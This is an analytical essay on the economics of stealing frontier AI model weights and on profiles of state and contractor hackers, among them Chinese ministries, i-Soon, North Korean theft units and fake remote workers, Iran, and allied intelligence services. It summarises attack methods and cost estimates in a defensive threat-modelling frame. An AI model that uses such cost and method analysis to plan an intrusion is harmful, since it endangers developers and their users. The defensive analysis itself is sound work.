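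Any one copy of a model loses value over time. Weights that take three years to steal would be worth about $44 million by the time the attacker had them. If a rival four months behind spends eight months stealing a model, it will probably have overtaken that model already. Patient attackers avoid this problem by keeping their access and taking whichever model is newest. Lasting access can gain value, because next year's model will cost $3.5 billion if training costs keep growing at 3.5 times a year.

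### Changing the assumptions

Estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of about 1.6 a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6, with a range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's newsletter offers a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute.

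A thief would want to know what it would cost to match the model now, and MIRI's estimate comes closest to answering that. But Epoch AI warns that such estimates often fit a line through a handful of models, and that some have produced absurd rates. Gundlach's figure leaves out gains from better data, which may account for much of the progress, so it probably makes weights seem to hold their value longer than they do.

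The table shows break-even budgets for an eight-month operation with a 20% chance of success, ignoring the cost of getting caught. The $300 million column is closer to public estimates of what a final training run costs, and the $10 billion column applies to an attacker who would otherwise have to repeat the whole research programme.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Value left after eight months | $300 million to rebuild at first | $1 billion | $10 billion |
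|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 73% | $44 million | $146 million | $1.5 billion |
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 50% | $30 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 30% | $18 million | $61 million | $606 million |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 22% | $13 million | $43 million | $431 million |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 7% | $4 million | $13 million | $130 million |

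Fourteen of the fifteen budgets are above the OC4 ceiling of $10 million, so the conclusion that an OC4 operation can pay for itself holds for most of them. The budgets vary too much to support the claim that the budget is "ten times OC4". Cheaper chips lower the figures further: Epoch AI's dashboard shows chip performance per dollar rising 49% a year, which would cut the $100 million to about $77 million.

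The chance of success affects the budget as much as any other number in the table, and it is the only one the developer controls. Lowering it from 20% to 2% cuts every budget by a factor of ten, which brings all the budgets in the $1 billion column to $15 million or less.

### State budgets and the cost of one more operation

The public figures for judging whether a state could pay $100 million for one theft are old and rough. RAND cites $3.7 billion that the US Defense Department budgeted for cyber operations in 2020, $2.6 billion for related training, and a reported $400 million to $800 million a year for North Korea. For China, it gives a headcount of more than 175,000 hackers, which an FBI director implied. The $3.7 billion covers a single US department, and none of these figures shows how much is spent on breaking into companies.

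$100 million is less than 3% of the American budget for one year and between an eighth and a quarter of North Korea's. An operation at the OC5 ceiling, spread over three years, would cost about $333 million a year, which is 9% of the American budget but between 40% and 80% of everything North Korea reportedly spends on hacking. Such an operation might be worthwhile for both countries under the break-even rule, but only the United States could run it without giving up most of its other hacking.

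As the low OC4 budget implied, however, a state with a large programme pays only the marginal cost of one more operation. Suppose the tools for a theft cost $50 million to develop and the operation costs another $10 million to run. If the target model cost $300 million to train, the break-even budget is $30 million. A newcomer would have to spend $60 million and should give up, but a state that already has the tools would spend only $10 million.

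A state that already built the tools for other targets pays $10 million for the attack. It also risks losing the tools, because a defender who discovers the intrusion can study them and publish how they work. A 20% chance of losing tools worth $50 million adds an expected loss of $10 million, and the total of $20 million is still below break-even. The full $50 million would count only if the state had to build new tools for this target. An analyst who adds up the full cost of everything an attack uses will therefore conclude too often that a state wouldn't bother.

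### Errors in using the estimate

The cost of the final training run alone can misstate what a model is worth to an attacker. It leaves out the experiments an inexperienced attacker would have to repeat to train their own, and it overstates the value to a thief who can neither run the model nor find a buyer. It is also a poor guide to the model's value to a group that wants it for harm and could never have trained one.

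Cheaper substitutes can remove most of the value of stolen weights. Many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a rival may also learn a good deal by distillation. If an attacker could bring an open-weight model up to the stolen model's level with $50 million of extra training, the stolen weights are worth $50 million to that attacker, whatever they cost the developer. At a 20% chance of success, the break-even budget is $10 million, which is the OC4 ceiling.

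Ordinary paid access is also a substitute for theft. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates a factor of 13 a year since 2023. At Roodman's rate, buying the performance of a model stolen eight months ago now costs less than a fifth of what it did then. Paid access still comes with the developer's limits and monitoring, which matter a great deal to someone planning an attack and hardly at all to someone who wants cheap software written.

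The rule works best for companies and gangs, which have to recover what they spend. States don't have to, and they may pay far more than break-even because they fear falling behind a rival power. They may also pass up a profitable theft to protect a trade negotiation, or because their best people are busy with a war. An intelligence service with a fixed budget weighs a theft against other operations that the developer can't see. For states, the break-even figure is more useful for judging whether an attack would be cheap compared with what the state already spends. A figure below the cost of an attack is weak evidence that a state won't attempt one.

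## China's state agencies and their contractors

China appears in AI developers' threat models more often than any other state. The break-even rule applies poorly to China because several Chinese bodies choose targets, each with its own aims and budget. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the Ministry of Public Security and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) all run hacking operations, and private companies work for all three.

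### Who does what

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) combines foreign intelligence with counterintelligence and the suppression of political threats at home. *A three-beat waltz* (Chavane, 2024), a study for the French security company Sekoia, traces most operations attributed to China since 2021 to the MSS rather than the army. The ministry's provincial departments have wide freedom in their operations and buy help from private companies. They probably also get some equipment from the central ministry, so they may use tools they could not have built themselves. *BIETA* (Thorne, 2025) describes a Beijing institute that is almost certainly affiliated with the MSS and likely a front for one of its research institutes. The institute's work includes developing ways to hide messages inside ordinary files.

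The Ministry of Public Security is the national police force. Its hackers mostly pursue dissidents and critics, so a developer's chat logs might interest them more than its model weights.

China's army used to be the main thief of commercial secrets. Uren (2024), in *The PLA's Cyber Operations Go Dark*, writes that one Shanghai unit, known as APT1, took hundreds of terabytes from nearly 150 organisations before the security company Mandiant exposed it in 2013. Reports of army hacking then became rarer. In April 2024 Beijing dissolved the force that had held the army's cyber units and created a separate Cyberspace Force. Costello (2025), in *The Cyberspace Force*, worked out its structure from thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents and other public records. Five regional bases collect intelligence for the military theatres, and a new Cyberspace Operations Base runs the offensive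 units.

Costello argues that the reforms ended the army's "smash and grab" raids on companies and turned its hackers towards military intelligence and preparation for war. If so, the army has less reason to steal from an AI developer than in 2013. But its units now share software flaws, tools and servers that each used to acquire separately, which makes each additional operation easier. Uren adds that the army's hundreds of operators must be doing something, and that victims in government and defence rarely publicise breaches. The drop in reports may partly reflect quieter work.

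### What the i-Soon leak showed

In February 2024 a leaker who has not been publicly identified posted more than 570 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight of the company's employees and two police officers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, i-Soon worked with at least 43 Ministry of State Security and police bureaus, which sometimes operated independently of one another. It had over 100 employees at times and took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021.

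i-Soon's prices were low. Prosecutors allege that it charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* reports a fee of $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and lower fees for data from other ministries. Since i-Soon charged for successes, each fee also had to cover failed attempts. If one attempt in four worked, a $75,000 fee would leave less than $19,000 for each attempt.

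i-Soon's tools and operations were of mixed quality. The company advertised an arsenal of zero-days and sold software that could sometimes get past a second login check on Outlook and Gmail accounts. It also sold a device, disguised as a portable phone charger, that sent data from a victim's network back to the hackers. SentinelOne found nothing surprising in the toolkit, and employees complained of low pay. One of the company's rules for deceptive emails repeated "no batch sending" three times, since mass mailings are easier to spot. Yet in 2017 its staff sent fake login links to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, without success. A similar attempt on the Commerce Department in 2018, by a man who had left i-Soon, failed partly because one of the department's agencies required a second proof of identity. The Justice Department's press release lists both the Defense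 Intelligence Agency and the Commerce Department as victims, so a reader who relied on it alone would overrate the attackers.

Contractors also choose their own targets. i-Soon sometimes broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards. *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (Schneier, 2025) describes another accused hacker, Yin Kecheng, who hoped to earn enough from one big target to buy a car. A Chinese contractor could therefore attack an AI developer without orders from Beijing. It would then need a buyer able to recognise what it had stolen, and a police bureau used to paying $55,000 for a ministry's files is a poor customer for model weights.

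### Early sight of software flaws

A Chinese regulation published in July 2021 requires companies doing business in China to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery, including flaws in products they use but did not make. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that demonstrates an attack. The ministry therefore often learns of a flaw before users can protect themselves.

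*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the industry ministry passes vulnerability reports to the police and to the national emergency response centre. The centre's own database is open to partner organisations, including the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. The MSS also runs a separate database, to which 151 companies supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical.

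Several findings suggest that state hackers use these flaws:

- In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the MSS database was holding back critical flaws for use in attacks.
- In 2022 Microsoft judged that the new rule had "likely" caused a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups. Cary and Del Rosso point out that it had less than a year of data.
- BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), from Germany's domestic intelligence service, states that offensive hackers can get information from the MSS database. i-Soon was a registered supplier to it, with a quota of at least five ordinary flaws a year, so one company was both feeding the database and hacking for the state.

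None of this evidence traces a flaw reported under the 2021 rule to a particular intrusion, and the counts of known attacks are evidence against such a link. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* attributes 12 zero-days to Chinese groups in 2023, five in 2024, and ten of the 104 found worldwide in the part of 2025 it covers. Recorded Future suspects that Beijing is saving its best flaws for a crisis, but concedes that defenders may be seeing fewer of them. The early access is well documented and some use of it is very likely, but how much is unknown.

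For a developer, what matters most is how much these flaws save the attacker. If 20 of the 141 critical flaws could each replace a $500,000 attack tool, the attacker would save $10 million a year, equal to a whole OC4 budget. The $500,000 figure is RAND's example price for a way into the Chrome browser.

That advantage may be shrinking. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026) reports the writer Chang Che's argument that AI has made flaws so easy to find that fixing them quickly now matters more than hoarding them. A week after a critical flaw in the web language PHP was disclosed, the United States had patched over a quarter of its exposed services and China had patched 4%. Chinese groups are also effective at exploiting publicly known flaws. Coker's *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports that they were exploiting one, React2Shell,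 within a day of its publication.

### Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for hackers who broke into at least nine American phone and internet companies, according to the White House in December 2024. They copied call records, intercepted some communications of people in government and politics, and took information about court-ordered wiretaps. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 American victims, and targets in 80 countries. Agencies from 13 countries said the activity began by 2021 and named three Chinese companies that had supplied products and services to Ministry of State Security and army units. The agencies had seen the group succeed in exploiting publicly known vulnerabilities but had not seen it use a zero-day.

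American agencies concluded in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water services in a war or major crisis. Its victims included operators with little worth spying on. The group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. It hides by using stolen accounts and the tools already installed on its victims' computers. Uren notes that officials have linked the group to the PLA in the press, but no official report has confirmed the link.

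An AI developer has reason to worry about both espionage and sabotage. A spy would want the weights, the research and customers' conversations. A saboteur might want to be able to shut down a training cluster during a conflict over Taiwan, and wouldn't need to steal anything first, so monitoring only for large outgoing copies of data would miss the saboteur.

### Placing them on RAND's scale

Each of these bodies can appear in several of RAND's categories. The placements below are rough, because prices are public only for the contractors.

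| Attacker | Typical operation | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor selling stolen email | A few people, weeks of work, up to $75,000 for a result | OC2 to low OC3 |
| Provincial MSS department with contractors | Months spent on a chosen company or ministry, with some custom tools | OC3 to OC4 |
| Salt Typhoon, per victim | Published flaws in network equipment, then long access | OC3 to OC4 |
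| Volt Typhoon, per victim | Stolen accounts, very careful hiding, years of access | OC4 |
| MSS headquarters or the Cyberspace Operations Base, on a top priority | Unpublished flaws, planted staff, tampering with suppliers | OC5 |

Salt Typhoon looks like OC5 if an analyst adds up all its victims, but the work done against any one phone company was probably far smaller. Volt Typhoon's five years of access don't necessarily imply an OC5 effort either. An intruder with a working password can maintain access with a few hours' work a month, whereas OC5 means up to a thousand people working for years.

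OC5 operations are also too large to be routine. If each of i-Soon's 43 client bureaus ran one operation at the OC5 ceiling, they would need 43,000 people and $43 billion. One OC4 operation each would take 4,300 people and $430 million, which a large state could provide. i-Soon's entire staff would have been just enough for one OC4 operation at a time.

A developer can therefore expect continual attacks from contractors and should plan for an OC4 operation. An OC5 operation would probably require officials in Beijing to decide that the developer's models matter more than the other work their best operators could be doing.

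### Interest in AI companies

The most cited recent evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike (2026), which attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions on the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026 to groups linked to China. It reasoned that AI is "likely a high-value target" because Beijing wants technological self-sufficiency. CrowdStrike made a stronger claim in the headline of its press release, that China steals AI capabilities it can't build.

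The published evidence for that headline is thin. The sector as CrowdStrike defines it covers hardware, chips, software and IT services, according to TechInformed, and the company's summary names no AI developer as a victim. Some of its examples suggest other motives. One group targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might carry government messages, and others sought access to technology firms' customers. CrowdStrike also attributes 47% of the sector's state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations to a single North Korean group. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they must count different things, and neither is a share of all state hacking.

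OpenAI reported in October 2024 that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had emailed its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment would have given the sender control of the recipient's computer, but OpenAI said the attempt failed. The method was ordinary, OC2 by RAND's definitions, and OpenAI did not show that a ministry had ordered the attempt. Chinese groups have stolen from large technology companies before, including Google in the Aurora intrusions of 2009 and Microsoft in the Storm-0558 email theft of 2023.

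American agencies also accuse six Chinese AI firms of large-scale distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI write in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

### Beijing's denials

China denies running these operations. After the i-Soon charges, Liu Pengyu, its embassy spokesman in Washington, called the allegations a "smear" and asked for evidence rather than "groundless speculation and accusations" (Fortune, 2025). In 2024, a Chinese government computer security centre argued that American agencies had invented the Volt Typhoon story. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the Volt Typhoon intrusions at a private meeting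 in Geneva, and that the Americans present took this as a warning over Taiwan.

The ten people charged in the i-Soon case were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, so no court had tested the evidence. The leaked files are stronger evidence than the charges alone because they include the company's own contracts and chat logs and match activity that security companies had already recorded. There is strong evidence that the Chinese state hires hackers, but much less that it has ordered an attack on a particular AI developer.

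### How profiling goes wrong

Treating ministries, contractors and AI firms as one attacker is a mistake. An analyst who combines Volt Typhoon's patience, the MSS's stock of software vulnerabilities and i-Soon's volume of work creates an opponent that doesn't exist, and may conclude that defence is hopeless. The names that security companies give to groups make this mistake harder to avoid. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* connects that single contractor to three groups that researchers had tracked separately. Chavane thinks most Chinese groups are mixtures of state and private hackers. Shared tools also make the groups harder to tell apart. Arghire (2026), in *US Disrupts Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking Tools*, reports that the US seized two programs, MicroScan and FishHub, that several Chinese groups had used against critical infrastructure, so finding either program on a network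 would not identify the intruder.

The other mistake is to treat ability as proof of an attempt. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching sensitive CIA and FBI networks with the help of an AI tool. It also mentions security reviews that found Anthropic and OpenAI still vulnerable to state-backed hackers, though Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. If the suspicion is right, the hackers could probably threaten an AI developer too, and the reviews suggest there are weaknesses they could exploit, but neither is evidence that anyone has tried.

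SentinelOne concluded from i-Soon's scattered jobs that a contractor's past targets don't predict its next ones, because it takes whatever work the bureaus offer. A developer that has never caught a Chinese contractor on its network could become a target as soon as one bureau asks for AI research.

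## Russia, North Korea, Iran and friendly governments

Chinese agencies serve an AI industry that could use almost anything stolen from a developer. Russia, North Korea and Iran have less use for a stolen model, and their attacks on companies have mostly had other motives. Russia's AI companies are weaker than China's, although its hackers are comparable. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told the US Senate that the intelligence agencies jointly consider China and Russia the most persistent and active cyber threats, and China the most capable competitor in AI.

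Developers' threat models rarely include friendly governments, although several of these governments have the skill to steal from a developer and some have stolen from companies in allied countries. The placements below are judgements based on public cases.

| Attacker | Likely interest in an AI developer | RAND category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian foreign intelligence (SVR) | Customers' conversations, a model for its own hackers | OC4, rising to OC5 for a top priority |
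| Russian military intelligence (GRU) | Disruption in a war, military uses of a model | OC4 |
| Russian domestic security (FSB) with hired criminals | Accounts of people it watches | OC3 to OC4 |
| North Korean theft units | Anything that leads to money | OC3 to OC4 |
| North Korean remote workers | A salary, then data to hold for ransom | OC2 by cost, with an insider's access |
| Iran | Damage, and help with hacking | Mostly OC2 to OC3; drones fall outside the scale |
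| Leading allied service | Customers' data, research | OC4 to OC5 |
| Rich partner state with few hackers of its own | An employee who can look things up | OC3 |
| The developer's own government | Whatever the law lets it demand | Outside the scale |

### Russia

The SVR collects political and military secrets and tries to stay hidden. Its best-known hackers, Cozy Bear, carried out the SolarWinds intrusion, according to Rodriguez and Harris, and later read the email of Microsoft executives.

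The GRU carries out sabotage as well as espionage. Its Sandworm unit cut the power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In June 2017 it spread NotPetya, a program that made computers unusable, through an update to a Ukrainian accounting package. The damage reached companies around the world that had nothing to do with the war, and RAND cites an estimated total above $10 billion. An AI developer could be harmed in the same way without being targeted if it uses software from a compromised supplier.

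The FSB is mainly a domestic security service, but it also hacks abroad and sometimes hires criminals to do it. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers and two criminal hackers over the theft of data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. The officers wanted the email of journalists, officials and business people. Prosecutors said one of the criminals also searched the stolen accounts for gift cards and credit card numbers. An analyst who saw only those searches would have mistaken the intrusion for ordinary crime.

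Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so Russia might be able to use stolen weights even though nothing public suggests that it could train a frontier model. Export controls have kept it from buying advanced chips openly since 2022, but the Russian company Yandex already had a computer called Chervonenkis in operation by 2021. It has about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or roughly 127 terabytes in total. If a stolen model takes up two terabytes, the machine could hold several dozen copies and still have room for working data. Each copy can serve many users at once, so that would be plenty for an intelligence service, though far too little for a national industry.

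Russia therefore has a narrower reason than China to steal a model. Stealing one could give its hackers and weapons designers a model without the developer's limits or monitoring, but Russia couldn't do much with the training methods. It can also use models without stealing them, by signing up as an ordinary customer. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI closed customer accounts that they linked to a GRU group, which had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar. They also closed customer accounts linked to North Korean and Iranian groups.

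A thief with little computing power could also trade the weights it stole. Gabbard's statement describes China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as cooperating only selectively, mostly in pairs and on single issues, because their interests diverge. Weights would be unusually easy to share because the giver keeps its own copy. No public evidence shows such a trade, but analysts who dismiss Russia as a threat because it lacks chips are assuming that one wouldn't happen.

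### North Korea's thefts

North Korea's hackers have to bring in money because sanctions cut the government off from most trade. Gabbard estimated that they probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That includes about $1.5 billion taken on 21 February from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. The FBI attributed that theft to North Korea within a week.

On 4 February, the thieves took over the laptop of a developer at Safe, a company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. From there they reached Safe's cloud account and altered the web page on which Bybit's managers signed. The page showed a routine transfer while the managers approved one that gave the thieves control of the funds. The altered code acted only on Bybit's transactions, so other customers noticed nothing. The thieves took the money 17 days after they took over the laptop.

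The Bybit theft can be used to estimate what North Korea gives up by attacking other targets. If a ten-person team costing $1 million for six months has a 5% chance of a theft on that scale, its expected return is $75 million. With a 20% chance of stealing the example developer's weights, the same team would need a buyer willing to pay $375 million to match that. Few if any buyers seem likely to pay a North Korean hacker that much, so money alone should keep most of these teams attacking cryptocurrency exchanges. But the 5% is invented, and at 0.5% the price needed falls to $37.5 million, which a rival might conceivably pay.

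Attacks meant to make money can still affect an AI developer. In 2026 attackers hijacked the account of the person who maintains Axios, a free package that programmers use to exchange data over the web, and published two versions containing a hidden program that gave them remote access to any computer that installed either one. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it tracks as UNC1069. According to The Hacker News (2026), an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the bad versions. That process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications, including ChatGPT, so that users' computers accept them as genuine.

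Anyone with that certificate could have made malicious software look like OpenAI's own. OpenAI replaced it, hired an outside firm to investigate, and found no unauthorised changes to its published software. The attackers had poisoned a package that many companies use, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were targeting OpenAI in particular. Under RAND's definitions, this was an untargeted operation regardless of the group's capabilities, but it still reached a frontier developer's build system.

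North Korea has some use for AI models. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) describes findings by the South Korean security firm Genians that the Kimsuky group had set up software to run AI models on its own machines and a tool to search documents. The programs, which include Ollama and GPT4All, are free and built for downloadable models. A group that sets up such software wants a model nobody can monitor, and a stolen frontier model would be better than a downloadable one. Running a frontier model would take servers that Kimsuky may not have but could rent under a false name.

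Headlines exaggerate North Korea's share of the threat. The headline *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026) appears to restate CrowdStrike's 47% figure, which is not a share of all attacks.

### Workers with false identities

North Korea also gets inside companies by having programmers, often working from China, apply for remote jobs under stolen American identities. The employer sends a laptop to a US address, where a paid helper plugs it in beside dozens of others in what investigators call a laptop farm. The programmer controls the laptop from abroad, and the salary goes to a shell company.

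The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* gives the fullest account of one such operation. Between about 2021 and October 2024, the operation used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, many of them in the Fortune 500, and earned over $5 million. Two organisers received sentences of nine and nearly eight years in April 2026.

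The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026) describes a newer case involving more than 70 companies. In it, the FBI also reported charges against 14 people, operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and the seizure of nearly 190 devices. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, adds that the scheme earned more than $3 million and that the companies that hired the workers included cybersecurity firms. The department didn't tell Greig whether the raids and the indictment were part of the same case, so the figures shouldn't be combined.

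The two schemes brought in about $8 million over several years, while the department believes that these workers together earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Either investigators have found only a small part of the activity or the estimate is too high. The schemes are spreading. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reports job applications outside computing, and Park (2026), in *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*, reports the first suspected case at a South Korean company that police there have disclosed.

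Most of these workers seem to want the salary, but some also steal data. In early 2024 a member of the first scheme copied files, including export-controlled technical data, from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The U.S. Department of Justice has also accused such workers of stealing employers' data and demanding payment for it. In July 2026 the United States and ten allies issued an alert, covered in The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers* (2026), that described the workers as an insider threat. Among public cases, the defence contractor is the closest to an AI developer. Prosecutors haven't named most of the employers, so the cases don't show whether any of them was a frontier developer.

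RAND's experts gave OC1 to OC3 a low score for getting an agent hired, so defences against planted applicants begin only at SL4. These schemes cast doubt on that score. The American helpers in the first scheme received nearly $700,000 in total, or less than $7,000 for each company that hired one of the workers, which is within an OC2 budget. That sum leaves out the workers' own time and the many applications that must have failed, and a programmer with an ordinary job would still need several more steps to reach a model's weights. RAND's score may also assume an agent in a sensitive post. Even so, a company that hires people it has never met should probably move some checks down to SL2 or SL3. Meeting each new employee in person and handing over the laptop there would defeat the arrangement for the price of a plane ticket.

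### Iran

Iran's hackers work mainly for the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry. They spy on dissidents and neighbours, but they stand out for how often they retaliate with destructive attacks. In 2012 they erased about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. In 2023 a group tied to the Guards took over Israeli-made control equipment at American water utilities, mostly by trying the factory password, a method an amateur could have used. In March 2026 Handala, a group that researchers link to the intelligence ministry, claimed an attack that wiped devices at the American medical equipment maker Stryker.

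By then Iran was at war with the United States. Gabbard described the Iranian government as "intact but largely degraded" and still attacking American and allied interests in the Middle East. That month Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a site in Bahrain. The Revolutionary Guards later threatened the Stargate data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

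RAND's scale is of little help in assessing drone attacks on data centres, because its categories and scores concern the theft of model weights. Common estimates put the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000, a tenth or less of RAND's example price for a way into the Chrome browser. A criminal gang could afford one, but it has nowhere to launch it from and no government to protect it afterwards. A developer's exposure depends on where it builds. Data centres in Ohio and Abu Dhabi may run the same software and face the same hackers, but only the one in Abu Dhabi is within range of Shaheds launched from Iran.

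Protecting weights against destruction can also make them easier to steal. A copy at another site protects against the loss of a building, but RAND lists additional, less secure copies as an attack vector, and from SL2 upwards it recommends that companies limit and track all copies. An encrypted backup at a second guarded site serves both aims, as long as staff don't rush to make more copies during a crisis.

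Iran has more reason to damage an AI developer than to steal its weights. It has few advanced chips to run them on, and its groups have used commercial models as customers. Most of its known operations fit OC2 or OC3, though some of its espionage groups may reach OC4. Gabbard expects the government, if it survives, to spend years rebuilding its missile and drone forces.

### Allies that spied on allies

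In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of its secret documents. Some described spying on allied leaders, including the German chancellor. Others showed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had been copying data as it travelled between Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. The NSA tapped the cables even though it could already get data from both companies legally, through orders under a surveillance law. Google sped up the encryption of those links when it found out.

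GCHQ also broke into Belgacom, Belgium's largest telephone company. Belgium was a fellow member of NATO and the European Union, and its government owned most of the company. GCHQ identified engineers with access to the network and sent them to fake copies of websites they used, including LinkedIn, which infected their computers. It seems to have wanted access to the equipment that handles calls from travellers' mobile phones. The intruders stayed for about two years. Swapping web pages in transit requires control of internet connections that a criminal group doesn't have, so this was at least an OC4 operation. GCHQ went through Belgacom's staff to reach other people's calls, and a state could likewise target an AI developer to reach its customers.

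The Crypto AG operation shows how patient a friendly intelligence service can be. The Swiss company sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, including members of NATO. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it for $5.75 million and had it sell weakened machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. The price, nearly $50 million in today's money for almost half a century of access, is above the OC4 budget ceiling but a small fraction of the OC5 ceiling. Vetting investors, which is part of RAND's SL4, would be the relevant defence.

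A government without good hackers can still get data by recruiting an insider. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi Arabia, a close partner of the United States, recruited two Twitter employees. Ahmad Abouammo, who handled media partnerships in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and at least $200,000. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who kept the site running, looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts, including those of Saudi dissidents. Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022.

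The payments to Abouammo, including the watch, totaled about $240,000, well within an OC3 budget. Alzabarah's job didn't require looking at users' personal data, and a system that required employees to give a reason before opening an account would have stopped him or exposed him early. Model weights need the same control, although a developer could lose everything in one copy, while Twitter lost records one account at a time.

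### What a government can do at home

RAND's scores mostly assume a foreign state stealing weights in secret. RAND warns that companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of hacking or physical operations on their own soil will have a "significantly harder time" than its analysis implies. A foreign service has to get an agent into the country, keep them from being arrested and move the data out. A domestic service can follow employees, enter buildings at night, and pressure the landlord, the power company or the telephone network, and the police won't intervene.

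Legal compulsion removes the need for most of that. A court order or ministerial notice can require the company to hand over the data, and those who receive one may not be free to tell customers or even colleagues. Requiring two approvals before anyone copies the weights protects against a bribed engineer, but not against an order, because both approvers would be doing their jobs by approving the copy. Under the break-even rule, the chance of success is close to 100% and the cost is some lawyers' time, so the limits are legal and political, and the budget hardly matters.

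Companies can resist government demands for access, within limits. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the order in court, and the FBI dropped the case after an outside firm found another way in, for which the FBI reportedly paid about $900,000. In January 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers a month later.

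An AI developer is in a weaker position than Apple was. Apple can design a system in which it never holds the customer's encryption key and so has nothing to surrender. A developer needs its weights to answer customers, so it always has them. It could keep the weights out of a particular country, though service there would be slower and it might lose that market. But the weights and the developer's headquarters will always be under some government's jurisdiction.

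Algorithmic insights are harder to seize, since a government would have to question researchers and understand their answers. But a government that doesn't need to act in secret can hire those researchers or order the company to explain its methods.

### When leaving friends out is a mistake

Developers have three defensible reasons for omitting friendly states from their threat models. Allies have little incentive to steal a model, since getting caught would harm them more than a copy would help them. They also have legal ways to request access. Finally, a company that wants government contracts, export licences and warnings about hackers has good reason not to call its partners attackers in a published document.

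The first reason applies to each friendly government separately, and there are many of them. If 30 friendly services could each mount an OC4 operation and each had a 1% chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tries would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. The figures are invented and the services' decisions aren't really independent, but small chances across many capable actors can add up to a risk worth planning for. The second reason did not hold in Google's case, where the NSA had a legal channel and used a secret one as well. Governments' intentions also change faster than buildings and contracts do. A partner that sees AI as a matter of national survival and has no frontier developer of its own may weigh the risk of scandal differently than it did in 2013.

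Leaving friendly governments out of a threat model does little harm for ordinary hacking. Locks and encryption work the same against any intruder, so a developer that has prepared for an OC4 operation by China has prepared for most of what an ally would try. The omission is a mistake where the friendly relationship itself gives the other state access. A partner state may host the data centre, invest in the company, supply its cleared contractors, or have power over an employee's relatives. Each of these tends to get fewer checks because the country is friendly.

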